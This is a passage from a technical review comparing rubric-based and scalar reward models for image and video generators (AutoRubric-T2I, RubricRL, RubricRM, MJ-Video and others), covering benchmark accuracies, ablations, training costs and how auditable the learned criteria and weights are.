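| Gemini-3-Flash with criteria from Pick-a-Pic | 71.4 | 66.8 | 70.3 |

On MMRB2, with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, the criteria learned from HPDv3 beat HPSv3 by 3.1 points and UnifiedReward by 2.7. These leads are modest, since a gap of about 2 points could easily arise by chance with 1,000 pairs. HPSv3 is ahead by 10.1 points on HPDv3's own test set, which has more than 34,000 pairs, so chance can't explain that gap.

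HPSv3 learned from many comparisons like those in the HPDv3 test, and a list of 20 criteria evidently leaves out much of what HPSv3 learned. But little of its advantage on HPDv3 carries over to MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on images from older generators become less accurate on images from newer ones. A general criterion, such as whether the image includes every requested object, may be less affected.

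The MMRB2 comparison also gives the learned criteria an advantage because their judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a newer model. Hu and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base of both HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. Before any preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 50.4% on these image pairs, while Qwen3-VL-8B gets 59.4%. End-to-end training therefore raised UnifiedReward 9.4 points above its base model, while the learned criteria raised Qwen3-VL-8B only 3.1 points above its score with direct comparison.

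Scalar models also improve with a newer base. *HPSv3++* (2026) moved HPSv3 to Qwen3-VL-8B and trained it on about 200,000 more comparisons, among other changes. The new model scored 86.7% on HPDv3, almost 23 points above the criteria with the same VLM as judge. The two papers' tests may differ slightly, because *HPSv3++* implies a score of 76.9% for the original HPSv3 and Kao and colleagues found 74.0%, but that difference is small compared with the 23-point gap.

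Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, trained a scalar model on over 3 million comparisons and reports that it scores more than 9 points higher than both HPSv3 and UnifiedReward on MMRB2. Kao and colleagues' result with Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that a few hundred comparisons can produce a reward model about as good as some widely used scalar ones. By August 2026, *RubricRM* (2026) had reached 72.0% on MMRB2 with a 9-billion-parameter model trained to judge images by criteria.

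### What the criteria add to a strong judge

Gemini-3-Flash scores 71.4% on MMRB2 when it judges with the best criteria, compared with 70.8% when it compares the two images directly. Qwen3-VL-8B gains more, possibly because Gemini wrote the criteria. They may give the smaller model some of Gemini's better judgment, and would help Gemini less because it already has that judgment.

Criteria learned from HPDv3, by contrast, raise Gemini's score from 65.6% to 70.0% on a large test. The 256 pairs seem to contain information about these annotators' preferences that Gemini doesn't apply unprompted.

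The criteria also help a judge score images one at a time. When Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B rate each image separately without criteria, it gave both images the same rating in about 63% of the MMRB2 pairs. Its accuracy was 26.5% if ties count as errors and 58.0% if they count as half right. With criteria, its accuracy was 62.5%. The rise from 26.5% to 62.5% that they highlight therefore comes mostly from breaking ties, and a fairer estimate of the gain is 4.5 points, from 58.0% to 62.5%. For Gemini, the corresponding gain is about 9 points, from 62.1% to 71.4%.

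Scoring each image separately is convenient for training, but it doesn't necessarily require fewer calls to the judge than comparing images in pairs. In Kao and colleagues' training runs, the generator makes 24 images per prompt. Scoring all of them on 20 criteria takes 480 calls, while comparing every pair once would take 276.

### Which steps improve accuracy

To see what each step contributes, Kao and colleagues started from AutoRule, an earlier method designed for text. It also extracts criteria from a model's explanations, but it gives them equal weights and doesn't revise the list. They then added their own steps one at a time, with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge. These are the accuracies on MMRB2:

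| Version | Criteria from HPDv3 | Criteria from Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 59.1 | 56.4 |
| Add L1 regression, with negative weights allowed | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Keep only positive weights | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Write new criteria from random pairs | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Write them from misranked pairs instead | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Start from more varied pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 |

Learning the weights barely helps when they can be negative. Keeping only positive weights adds 0.9 and 1.4 points, and switching from random to misranked pairs adds another 1.0 and 1.6. Choosing more varied pairs at the start matters about as much. This suggests that finding good criteria is more important than tuning their weights.

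On 1,000 pairs, no single step changes accuracy by much more than chance could, but every step improves it on both collections. On the larger test sets, which give a firmer estimate of the total effect, all the steps together raise accuracy from 62.8% to 63.9% on HPDv3 and from 59.8% to 63.2% on Pick-a-Pic when the criteria come from the same collection as the test.

### Training an image generator

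Kao and colleagues next used the criteria to train SD-3.5-Medium, an open image generator, with Flow-GRPO. Qwen3-VL-8B was the judge, and the weights stayed fixed during training. They tested the resulting generators on TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks of how well images follow their prompts, each with short and long prompts. The criteria in this table come from HPDv3:

| Reward used in training | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
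|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule criteria | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I criteria | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

The learned criteria gave the best result on all four tests. On TIIF's short prompts, their largest gain over HPSv3 among the categories shown was in reasoning, where they scored 74.6 and HPSv3 scored 65.8. HPSv3 made the generator worse than the original on both UniGenBench++ tests.

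Kao and colleagues give an example of how a scalar reward can go wrong. The prompt describes a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps with HPSv3, the generator adds a person who isn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gives the image a high score. The generator trained with the criteria shows only the hat and the snowball.

On three of the four tests, most of AutoRubric-T2I's advantage over HPSv3 came simply from using written criteria. On UniGenBench++'s long prompts, for example, AutoRule's equally weighted criteria beat HPSv3 by 3.7 points, and the learned criteria added only 0.6 more. Learning helped more with the Pick-a-Pic data, where the learned criteria beat AutoRule's by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

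Both benchmarks score how well images follow the prompt, so they might not show whether the images became less attractive. A human test covered both prompt following and attractiveness. Thirty graduate students each saw four images for each of 20 prompts, one from the original generator and one from each of three versions trained with a scalar reward, AutoRule or AutoRubric-T2I. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

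Kao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40.7% to 48.9%, which matches the interval for 600 independent votes. But 30 people voted on the same 20 sets of images, so a few especially good or bad images could shift many votes at once. The real uncertainty is larger, although a result this far above 25% is still encouraging.

### Can a person audit the criteria?

Kao and colleagues publish their final lists of criteria with weights. The list learned from HPDv3 for Qwen3-VL-8B has 19 criteria, all phrased as rules for an assistant's responses. Some are easy to understand, such as the rule that responses should "include all specific objects requested in the prompt", which has a weight of 0.50.

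Other criteria are much harder to audit. One, with a weight of 0.76, is that responses should "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when they look significantly better. This is a rule for choosing between two images, but the judge receives only one, so a "yes" could mean that the picture is striking, that it ignores part of the prompt, or both. Five criteria in the list rank one kind of failure against another in this way, and together they have about a third of the total weight. They are probably worded like this because Gemini wrote them by explaining choices between two images.

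The same list also has a criterion against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive, with a weight of only 0.02. Kao and colleagues' reward model probably doesn't favor atmosphere over the prompt as much as a literal reading of this criterion and the 0.76 one suggests. Other criteria about requested objects and details have much larger weights, and training with criteria from this collection made the generator better at following prompts. The judge probably doesn't apply the 0.76 criterion as written.

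The L1 penalty also leaves some repetition. Two criteria are about high resolution, with weights of 1.05 and 0.84. Their combined weight is larger than that of any single criterion in the list, so a reader looking only at the ranking would underestimate how much technical quality counts.

A criterion that rarely matters can also have a large weight. In the list learned from Pick-a-Pic for the larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, the top criterion (weight 1.84) is whether famous objects have the right surface, such as bare steel on a DeLorean, and the second (1.70) is about glass sculptures. For most prompts, the judge should answer "yes" to each criterion for both images. Criteria this specific may well come from just one or two of the 256 pairs.

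The lists also depend on the judge, since each describes what helps that judge predict people's choices. With HPDv3 data, the top criterion for Qwen3-VL-8B is lighting, color and atmosphere. For Qwen3-VL-32B it is detailed texture, followed by emotional expressions, which don't appear in the smaller judge's list.

Readers can therefore use the published lists to find suspicious criteria, but not to explain a score reliably. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kao and colleagues don't report how often the judge's answer to each criterion matches a person's. A developer could rewrite the comparative criteria as statements about a single image and have people check a sample of the judge's answers. The judge would have to rescore the 256 pairs on the rewritten criteria, but refitting the weights takes less than a second.

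## RubricRL and RubricRM: criteria written for each prompt

Suppose a user asks for "three red cups to the left of a sleeping cat". VisionReward and AutoRubric-T2I have no question about whether there are exactly three red cups, because their lists were fixed before the user wrote the prompt. At best, a fixed list can include a general question, such as whether the picture includes everything the prompt asked for. Pictures with two red cups and with no red cups should both get a "no", so a generator gets no reward for coming closer to the request.

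The alternative is to write new questions for every prompt. FIRM-Video does this for one part of its score, and RubricRL and RubricRM do it for images. Researchers first used this method to test image generators, and later to train them.

### Turning a prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to pick out the elements of a prompt, such as objects, colors, counts and actions, and write two questions about each. If the prompt asks for three cups, the questions about the count would be "Are there three cups?" and "How many cups are there?" Another language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question on which the two models disagree. A VLM answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers.

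These scores correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts. The correlation was 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older measure that turns the image and the prompt into lists of numbers and compares them.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. First, some questions repeat each other. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts counted only 65% of TIFA's as unique. In a plain average, asking about the cups twice doubles their weight. Second, VLMs give contradictory answers, for instance that there are no cups in the picture and that the cups are red.

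Cho and colleagues' method splits the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false and asks one question about each. It also records which questions depend on others. For example, "Are the cups red?" makes sense only if there are cups, and the question about position makes sense only if there are both cups and a cat. If the answer to a question is "no", the system also counts every question that depends on it as "no".

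Suppose the generator draws a sleeping cat and no cups. TIFA would average the VLM's own answers, shown here for the yes-or-no questions only. The last column applies the dependencies:

| Question | Depends on | VLM's answer | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | | no | no |
| Are there three cups? | cups | no | no |
| Are the cups red? | cups | yes | no |
| Is there a cat? | | yes | yes |
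| Is the cat sleeping? | cat | yes | yes |
| Are the cups to the left of the cat? | cups, cat | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.67** | **0.33** |

The system could also leave the dependent questions out of the average. Three questions would then remain, and the score would go back up to 0.67, even though the picture lacks half of what the prompt asked for.

Cho and colleagues tested all three options with PaLI, the VLM that Collins and colleagues also used. Counting dependent questions as "no" matched people's answers to the individual questions 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% for leaving them out and 65.2% for ignoring the dependencies. The correlation with people's overall ratings was almost the same for all three (0.57, 0.56 and 0.57). Dependencies therefore help mainly when someone wants to read the individual answers rather than just the total.

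Specific questions can still be hard for a judge. PaLI agreed with people on 83% of questions about whole objects, but on only 67% about counts and 14% about lettering. It nearly always answered "yes" if the picture contained any text, so a generator trained on its answers could be rewarded for signs with the wrong text. Newer VLMs read text much better, but counting is still a problem in RubricRL.

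RubricRL and RubricRM check only whether the picture matches the prompt, so an ugly picture of three red cups and a sleeping cat can get full marks if the prompt asked for those things.

### RubricRL: ten criteria with equal weights

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, made this kind of checklist into a training reward and added criteria about visual quality. OpenAI's o4-mini both writes the criteria and judges the images:

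1. o4-mini receives the prompt and a list of eight kinds of criterion: lettering, counts, attributes, actions, positions, coherence of the scene, aesthetic quality and style. It writes up to ten criteria, using only the kinds that are relevant to the prompt.
2. The system repeats this several times with the eight kinds in a different order, in case the order affects the result, and pools the criteria.
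3. o4-mini picks the ten most important criteria from the pool. Six or seven must be about matching the prompt, and three or four about visual quality.
4. For each generated image, o4-mini receives one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the image fully satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward is the average of the ten answers.

One example in the paper is a prompt for a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater. Its criteria include exactly one white cat, solid white fur, navy and white stripes on the sweater, and a dog that is kicking or dribbling a ball. The list for the cups could include a criterion that there are exactly three. If a picture has two cups and satisfies seven of the ten criteria, adding the third cup would raise its reward from 0.7 to 0.8.

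RubricRL has no dependencies between criteria, so the judge has to decide whether the cat's fur is white even if there is no cat in the picture.

Feng and colleagues describe a "prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism", but their formula gives each of the ten criteria a weight of one tenth. Only the choice of criteria adapts to the prompt. That choice still affects how much each part of the prompt counts. If three of the ten criteria are about the cups' number, color and position, the cups account for 30% of the reward.

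Users can change what RubricRL rewards by editing the list of kinds of criteria in the instructions. A company could remove aesthetic quality or add correct use of its logo. This is simpler than changing a question in VisionReward because there are no fitted weights to update. But o4-mini still determines whether the new kind is relevant to a prompt and whether it is included in the final ten criteria. Feng and colleagues didn't train a generator with edited criteria, so it is unclear how reliably such edits would change the images.

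### How much RubricRL improves a generator

Feng and colleagues trained four generators with RubricRL and with six other rewards, keeping the rest of the training the same. The other rewards included CLIPScore, the scalar preference model HPSv2, and fixed mixtures of several automatic measures. The two benchmarks were GenEval, which tests objects, counts, colors and positions, and DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. "Best rival" in the table is whichever of the six other rewards did best:

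| Generator | GenEval, untrained | GenEval, best rival | GenEval, RubricRL | DPG-Bench, untrained | DPG-Bench, best rival | DPG-Bench, RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 76.2 | 80.9 | **84.7** | 81.3 | 84.9 | **86.1** |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.4 | 57.3 | **60.1** | 78.0 | 80.2 | **81.4** |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.4 | **90.9** | 82.4 | 86.0 | **86.2** |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | **89.7** | 64.0 | 66.7 | **67.7** |

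RubricRL did best in all eight comparisons. Its lead was 2.9 to 5.6 points on GenEval and at most 1.2 points on DPG-Bench.

The comparison gives RubricRL an advantage, because the instructions for picking the ten criteria name GenEval and DPG and reserve places for what those benchmarks measure, such as counts, colors and positions. A reward model like HPSv2 learned general preferences, without any such guidance about the benchmarks.

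Much of the gain also depends on the judge. With o4-mini as the judge, Phi3 scored 84.7 on GenEval after training. When Feng and colleagues replaced o4-mini with Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, the score fell to 81.2 with the 32-billion-parameter judge and 79.6 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Training on CLIPScore alone gave 80.9, so a detailed checklist can be a worse reward than a simple score if the judge is weak.

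Checklist length mattered about as much. Phi3 scored 78.7 with four criteria, 83.3 with eight, 84.7 with ten and 84.3 with twelve. Letting the judge give partial credit instead of 1 or 0 lowered the score to 81.7. The drop came mostly from counting and the colors of several objects, where an answer is usually either right or wrong.

For 100 prompts, annotators found that 98.1% of the criteria were consistent with the prompt, and they agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's answers. However, o4-mini miscounted objects such as intertwined bicycles and overlapping zebras, more often when the generator's images were poor. Feng and colleagues think this is why training didn't improve counting in Qwen2.5, the weakest generator. Its score on the counting part of GenEval went from 25.0 to 24.7, while Phi3's rose from 45.6 to 61.3.

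RubricRL training improved the generators' prompt following without making their pictures less attractive. A separate model that predicts aesthetic ratings scored Phi3's images at 4.96 before training and 5.36 after, higher than with any other reward. For Qwen-Image, only HPSv2 produced a higher score. In a test with 100 prompts, people also chose the picture from the RubricRL-trained generator most often.

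Each training prompt requires 160 judgments, because each of its 16 images is checked against ten criteria. One pass through the training data for Phi3 took about 35 hours and cost about $1,180 in o4-mini fees, while a pass with CLIPScore took 17 hours.

### RubricRM: one model writes the rubric and applies it

RubricRL needs a strong outside model for every answer and weights all its criteria equally. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba trained a smaller model that writes weighted criteria and applies them itself. It receives a prompt and two images, writes three to five criteria with weights that add up to 100%, and scores both images on each criterion from 0 to 4. The image with the higher weighted sum wins.

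One example asks for a flooded cranberry bog with red berries and geese flying in a V:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the prompt | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Realism and detail | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Composition and aesthetics | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Logical consistency | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4.00** | **1.10** |

Under the instructions, each criterion should cover one distinct aspect, but these four overlap. The water and berries in image B form strange horizontal stripes, which the model mentions under adherence, composition and logical consistency, so the image loses points three times for one fault. Written weights, unlike VisionReward's fitted ones, don't correct for overlap.

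Kan and colleagues also say that the model writes separate score levels for each criterion. But their published instructions contain one general scale for all criteria, from 0 for "failed" to 4 for "excellent", and the two complete examples in the paper don't include any other levels. A user who sees that image B got 1 for realism therefore can't tell what would have earned it a 2.

### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

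Human preference data records which image people chose, but not the criteria they used or how they weighted them. Kan and colleagues therefore gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the prompt, both images and the human choice, and had it write a full rubric with weights and score both images. The system discarded any example where Gemini's totals favored the image people had rejected. The final text-to-image dataset has 31,835 pairs.

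In the first of two training stages, the model learns to reproduce Gemini's complete text, including the criteria, weights and scores, for about 17,000 pairs. The input omits the human choice, so the model has to infer the preference.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the other 15,000 pairs. Here the model receives Gemini's rubric and writes only the analysis and the scores. Its reward depends on how closely its score gaps match Gemini's. Let gᵢ be the model's score for the first image on criterion i minus its score for the second, and let tᵢ be the same gap in Gemini's scores. The reward is

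R = w₁b₁φ₁ + w₂b₂φ₂ + … + wₙbₙφₙ, where bᵢ = 1 − |gᵢ − tᵢ| / 8.

The weights w come from the rubric. The largest possible difference between two gaps is 8, so b runs from 0 to 1. The factor φ is 1 if both gaps favor the same image or both are ties, 0.6 if only one of them is a tie, and 0.1 if they favor different images.

In an example from the paper, the prompt is "writer creates stories, Overhead shot":

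| Criterion | Weight | Gemini's scores | Model's scores | b | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Depiction of the theme | 0.3 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.26 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **0.63** |

The second image scores higher overall in both sets of scores, so a reward based only on the final verdict would have given the model full marks. This reward penalizes the model for ranking the two images in the opposite order on theme.

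The reward depends only on the gaps between scores. If Gemini's scores are 4 and 3, the model gets the same reward for giving 4 and 3 as for giving 1 and 0. This stage therefore doesn't teach the model how good an image is on its own, so a total of 2.5 doesn't necessarily mean the image is mediocre.

Kan and colleagues keep the rubric fixed in this stage because they can't compare gaps if each attempt has different criteria. So the reinforcement learning doesn't directly improve the model's choice of criteria or weights, which the model learns only by imitating Gemini.

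### What the rubrics add to accuracy

Kan and colleagues tested the models on MMRB2 and on about 1,700 image comparisons from GenAI-Bench. The table gives preference accuracy in percent for the version with 9 billion parameters, which started from the open VLM Qwen3.5-9B:

| Reward model | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without further training | 66.9 | 63.4 |
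| Qwen3.5-9B trained only on human choices | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on Gemini's rubrics | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| The same with reinforcement learning (RubricRM) | **72.0** | **74.1** |

RubricRM beats HPSv3 by 11.8 points on MMRB2, but more than half of that lead comes from its newer base model, which scores 6.7 points above HPSv3 before RubricRM's training. On GenAI-Bench, the base model starts well behind HPSv3, so training accounts for RubricRM's whole lead.

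The third and fourth rows are more informative about the value of rubrics because they use the same base model and human preferences. Training on the preferences alone didn't help on MMRB2, while training on the rubrics added 3.4 points. Training on rubrics was better in 11 of 12 comparisons across two model sizes and six benchmarks for image generation and editing.

This is stronger evidence for criteria than Collins and colleagues' experiment was against them, because the models are current and can look at the images directly. But the rubrics also contain Gemini's descriptions and reasoning, which the human choices don't, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model (Gemini scores 74.4% on MMRB2), whatever form its explanations take. Training another copy on Gemini's free-form explanations of the same choices would show how much the weighted criteria matter.

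There is also some evidence that adapting the criteria helps. UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning but uses fixed criteria, scores 65.5% on MMRB2 and 72.8% on GenAI-Bench with the same base model. It was trained on different data, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

Kan and colleagues tested RubricRM only on choosing between images. Unlike RubricRL, it wasn't used to train a generator, so their results don't show how reliable its scores remain when a generator is trained to raise them.

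### Written weights are harder to audit

VisionReward's table of weights shows that safety has zero weight, so a reader can learn this without scoring any clips. RubricRM has no such table because its weights change with the prompt. Realism may have a weight of 30% for one prompt and zero for the next, so an auditor has to collect many rubrics and look for patterns.

Kan and colleagues sorted the image criteria in the rubrics Gemini wrote as training data into 12 groups. The most common were visual quality (18% of all criteria) and the accuracy of the main subject (15%). The average weights differ little between groups, from 24% for realism to 33% for matching the prompt. In a typical rubric with four criteria, equal weights would be 25% each. Individual rubrics may vary more, but on average the choice of criteria seems to matter more than the weights.

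Unlike fitted weights, written weights don't adjust to the judge's mistakes. RubricRM can give 40% of the weight to the number of cups even if it can't count them. The weights also aren't fitted to human choices, so a one-point lead doesn't correspond to any particular probability that people prefer the image.

A more serious problem is that RubricRM may choose criteria to suit its verdict. It receives both images before it writes the rubric, and it learned from a teacher that was also given the winner. If image A has better lighting and image B has a more accurate subject, a model that already favors A could include lighting and give it a high weight. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the model would have written the criteria to justify a decision it had already made.

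RubricRL avoids this problem because it writes and stores its criteria before the generator makes any images. RubricRM could do the same by writing the rubric from the prompt alone. Comparing rubrics written with and without the images, on the same pairs, would show how much the images influence the choice of criteria.

Kan and colleagues warn that RubricRM's criteria, weights and scores aren't "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision". They recommend treating these as the model's judgments and checking the model on the kind of images it will be used for.

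### How stable the rubrics are

If a rubric reflects what matters for a prompt, the model should write a similar one each time. Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five rubrics for each MMRB2 example, with some randomness in the wording, and measured how similar the criteria were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.76 for rubrics written for the same prompt, 0.60 for different prompts of the same type, and 0.56 for prompts of different types.

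The figures are in the order one would hope for, but the last makes the first less impressive, since even rubrics for unrelated prompts are fairly similar. This is probably because most rubrics cover both visual quality and the subject.

The weights of matching criteria differed by 0.10 on average between rubrics for the same prompt, which is a lot when a typical weight is about 0.25. If image A is two points better on the subject and image B is two points better on lighting, moving 0.10 of weight from the subject to lighting changes the difference between their totals by 0.4, enough to reverse a close decision. The test covered only the rubrics, so it doesn't show how often the verdict changed.

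In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each wrote rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, again given the human choice. Two models' rubrics shared at least one criterion 91.5% of the time, but on average only about half of the criteria overlapped. Kan and colleagues consider this substantial agreement, and note that different valid criteria can support the same preference. That is reasonable, but it also means a rubric that leads to the human choice may not contain people's reasons for it.

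### Auto-Rubric as Reward: criteria without a sum

A reward model can also use written criteria without adding up scores. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), as in AutoRubric-T2I, a VLM turns its explanations of human choices into criteria. A separate check keeps the criteria that lead to the same choice the human made, and a language model combines them into a single rubric. This process uses as few as 100 preference pairs. The judge reads the whole rubric, the prompt and both images, then picks the better image.

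The argument for a single verdict is that the judge can take into account how criteria affect each other, which a weighted sum can't. But nobody can recompute the verdict or find out how much each criterion counted. The judge writes a reason for its choice, but it may not have based the choice on that reason.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its rubrics as specific to each prompt, but its training procedure reuses one stored rubric for every prompt in a task. The published rubric for image generation has ten themes, including architecture, lighting, texture, anatomy and lettering. None of them covers whether the picture contains the objects the user requested. For the three red cups, the judge gets the prompt and this general rubric, and has to notice a missing cup without a criterion for it.

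The rubric still improved accuracy on MMRB2, from 57.6% to 62.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 75.1% to 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kao and colleagues got 62.5% on the same test with Qwen3-VL-8B by adding up weighted answers, which suggests that using a sum anyone can check reduces accuracy very little.

Another drawback of comparing two images at once is that their order can change the result. On HPDv3, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 84.5% of the time with the images in their original order and 49.9% with the order reversed. The rubric only reduced this gap from 34.6 points to 31.6. Adding human-selected examples of preferences, with reasons, cut it to 10.3. RubricRL doesn't have this problem because its judge sees one image at a time. RubricRM compares two images, but Kan and colleagues don't report its accuracy with the order reversed.

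The rubric made a smaller difference in training. FLUX.1 Dev's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.77 when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of two images without a rubric, and to 0.80 when it used one. Most of the improvement therefore came from Gemini's comparisons rather than from the rubric.

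## MJ-Video and SG-PVR: two other designs for video

RubricRL and RubricRM judge single images. A video can also fail in ways that no single frame shows. Events can happen in the wrong order, a face can change halfway through, a walking figure can glide over the ground, or the brightness can flicker.

Suppose a prompt describes a toddler who plays on the grass before he picks up a water bottle and drinks. The judge can answer "Is there a water bottle?" from a single frame. To answer "Does he play before he picks up the bottle?", it has to compare several frames and keep track of their order, because a clip with the events reversed could contain nearly the same frames.

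### How well judges answer questions about video

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a benchmark of whether video generators can work out what should happen next. For a prompt about putting a wooden ball and an iron ball into water, some questions cover whether the balls go in, and others whether they then behave as they should. GPT-5 drafted the questions, people corrected them, and a judge answers each one "good", "medium" or "bad".

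People also answered 813 of the questions, covering 80 generated clips. OpenAI's o3 matched their answers 85.1% of the time. GPT-5 matched 80.0%, and seven other models matched between 67% and 76%.

Each clip had about ten questions. If o3's errors were independent, it would match people's answers to every question for only about one clip in five. Errors affect a total score less, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

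The 85% figure also includes easy questions. Eight of the ten generators in the benchmark score above 70 out of 100 on visual fidelity, so "good" is probably the right answer to many questions about clarity and noise. Agreement on physics or the order of events could be lower. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are probably better, although GPT-5 did worse here than the older o3.

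### MJ-Video: 28 criteria and a gate

VisionReward multiplies each answer by the same weight for every clip. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, built a reward model that computes new weights for each clip. It scores 28 criteria in five groups, which the paper calls aspects:

| Aspect | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Alignment | objects, attributes, actions, count, location |
| Safety | crime, shocking content, disgusting content, two kinds of sexual content, political sensitivity |
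| Fineness | distorted faces, distorted limbs, distorted objects, poor focus, motion blur |
| Coherence and consistency | spatial layout, continuity of action, disappearing objects, sudden background changes, lighting, flicker, drifting objects |
| Bias and fairness | gender, age, job, race, education |

Judging any of the seven coherence criteria requires several frames. Annotators rated both clips in each of 5,421 pairs as good, average or bad on every criterion. They also chose the better clip on each aspect and overall.

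MJ-Video doesn't answer questions in words. InternVL2-2B, a small VLM, turns the prompt and clip into a list of numbers, h. One layer computes the 28 criterion scores from h, and two small networks, called gates, compute the weights. This arrangement is a mixture of experts, in which a gate decides how much each specialized part counts. The total is

r = Σᵢ Aᵢ(h) Σₜ vₜ(h) sₜ(h).

Here sₜ is the score on criterion t, vₜ is that criterion's share of its aspect, and Aᵢ is the weight of aspect i. The shares within each aspect add up to 1, and so do the five aspect weights. If alignment has a weight of 0.5 and object count has a 0.4 share of alignment, object count has a weight of 0.2 in the total.

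The table gives preference accuracy in percent, with half credit when a model gives both clips the same score:

| Reward model | MJ-Bench-Video | SafeSora | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B before training | 47.9 | 50.3 | 55.4 |
| VideoScore | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| MJ-Video | **68.8** | **64.2** | **70.3** |

The first column is Tong and colleagues' own benchmark, whose training part includes pairs from SafeSora. On GenAI-Bench, the only set unconnected to that training data, the lead over VideoScore shrinks to 1.1 points.

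Even the 10.3-point lead in the first column is less certain than it looks. Tong and colleagues set aside 1,085 pairs for testing, but the comparison seems to use only about 118, because the published accuracies of VideoScore and six other models all match a whole number divided by 118. With so few pairs, each accuracy could vary by about 4 points by chance.

Tong and colleagues consider VisionReward's fixed regression too simple for human preferences, but they didn't test MJ-Video against VisionReward. Xu and colleagues found that VisionReward beat VideoScore by 3.0 points on GenAI-Bench, a larger lead than MJ-Video's. VisionReward's judge is more than six times as large as MJ-Video's, so this doesn't show that fixed weights are better than gates, but there is also no sign that gates are better.

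The results for faults between frames are worse. MJ-Video's accuracy on flicker is 84.8%, but its F1 score is 45.9. This F1 score averages how well a model identifies each of two labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. An F1 that low at 84.8% accuracy means the model correctly identified none of the clips with the rarer label, presumably the ones that flicker. The scores for disappearing objects, background changes, lighting and drift imply the same failure. Xu and colleagues balanced their training answers to avoid this problem, but Tong and colleagues don't describe doing so.

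### What changing weights do to an audit

One of Tong and colleagues' examples shows how a gate can be useful. The first clip looks better but doesn't match the prompt. MJ-Video puts more weight on alignment with the prompt, so it scores the second clip higher, which people also preferred. VideoScore scores the first clip higher.

But the gates receive the clip as well as the prompt, so two clips made from the same prompt can get different weights. Here is an invented example with two criteria:

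| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for following the prompt | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score for a steady picture | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight on following the prompt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight on a steady picture | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.50** | **0.70** |

Clip A is better on both criteria but still loses. This can't happen with fixed, nonnegative weights. Under a gate, a question's weight may differ between the clips, so the question can decide the comparison even if its answer is the same for both.

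Auditing MJ-Video, like auditing RubricRM, requires collecting weights from many examples. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the gate weights criteria by their relevance to the prompt or gives more weight to whichever criteria an attractive clip scores well on. A gate that received only the prompt, like the prompt-dependent weights that Laguna and colleagues used for text, would at least apply the same weights to both clips.

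The criterion scores are also prone to leakage. The last stage of training adjusts the scores and weights together to fit people's overall choices, so a score for "flicker" can come to reflect other things people like. The published formula makes this harder to detect because it multiplies each score by its weight before comparing it with the human rating, so a low value could mean either a bad clip or an unimportant criterion.

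In Tong and colleagues' ablations, replacing the whole structure with a layer that outputs one overall score lowered the model's accuracy by an average of about 5% across the three test sets. This supports splitting preference into criteria, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. That would require a comparison with a version that has the same criteria and fixed weights.

### SG-PVR: checking claims against a timeline

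SG-PVR, a 2026 reward model from Korea University, deals with the order of events more directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*, have one VLM carry out four steps:

1. It describes the clip as a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each relation has a start and end time in seconds.
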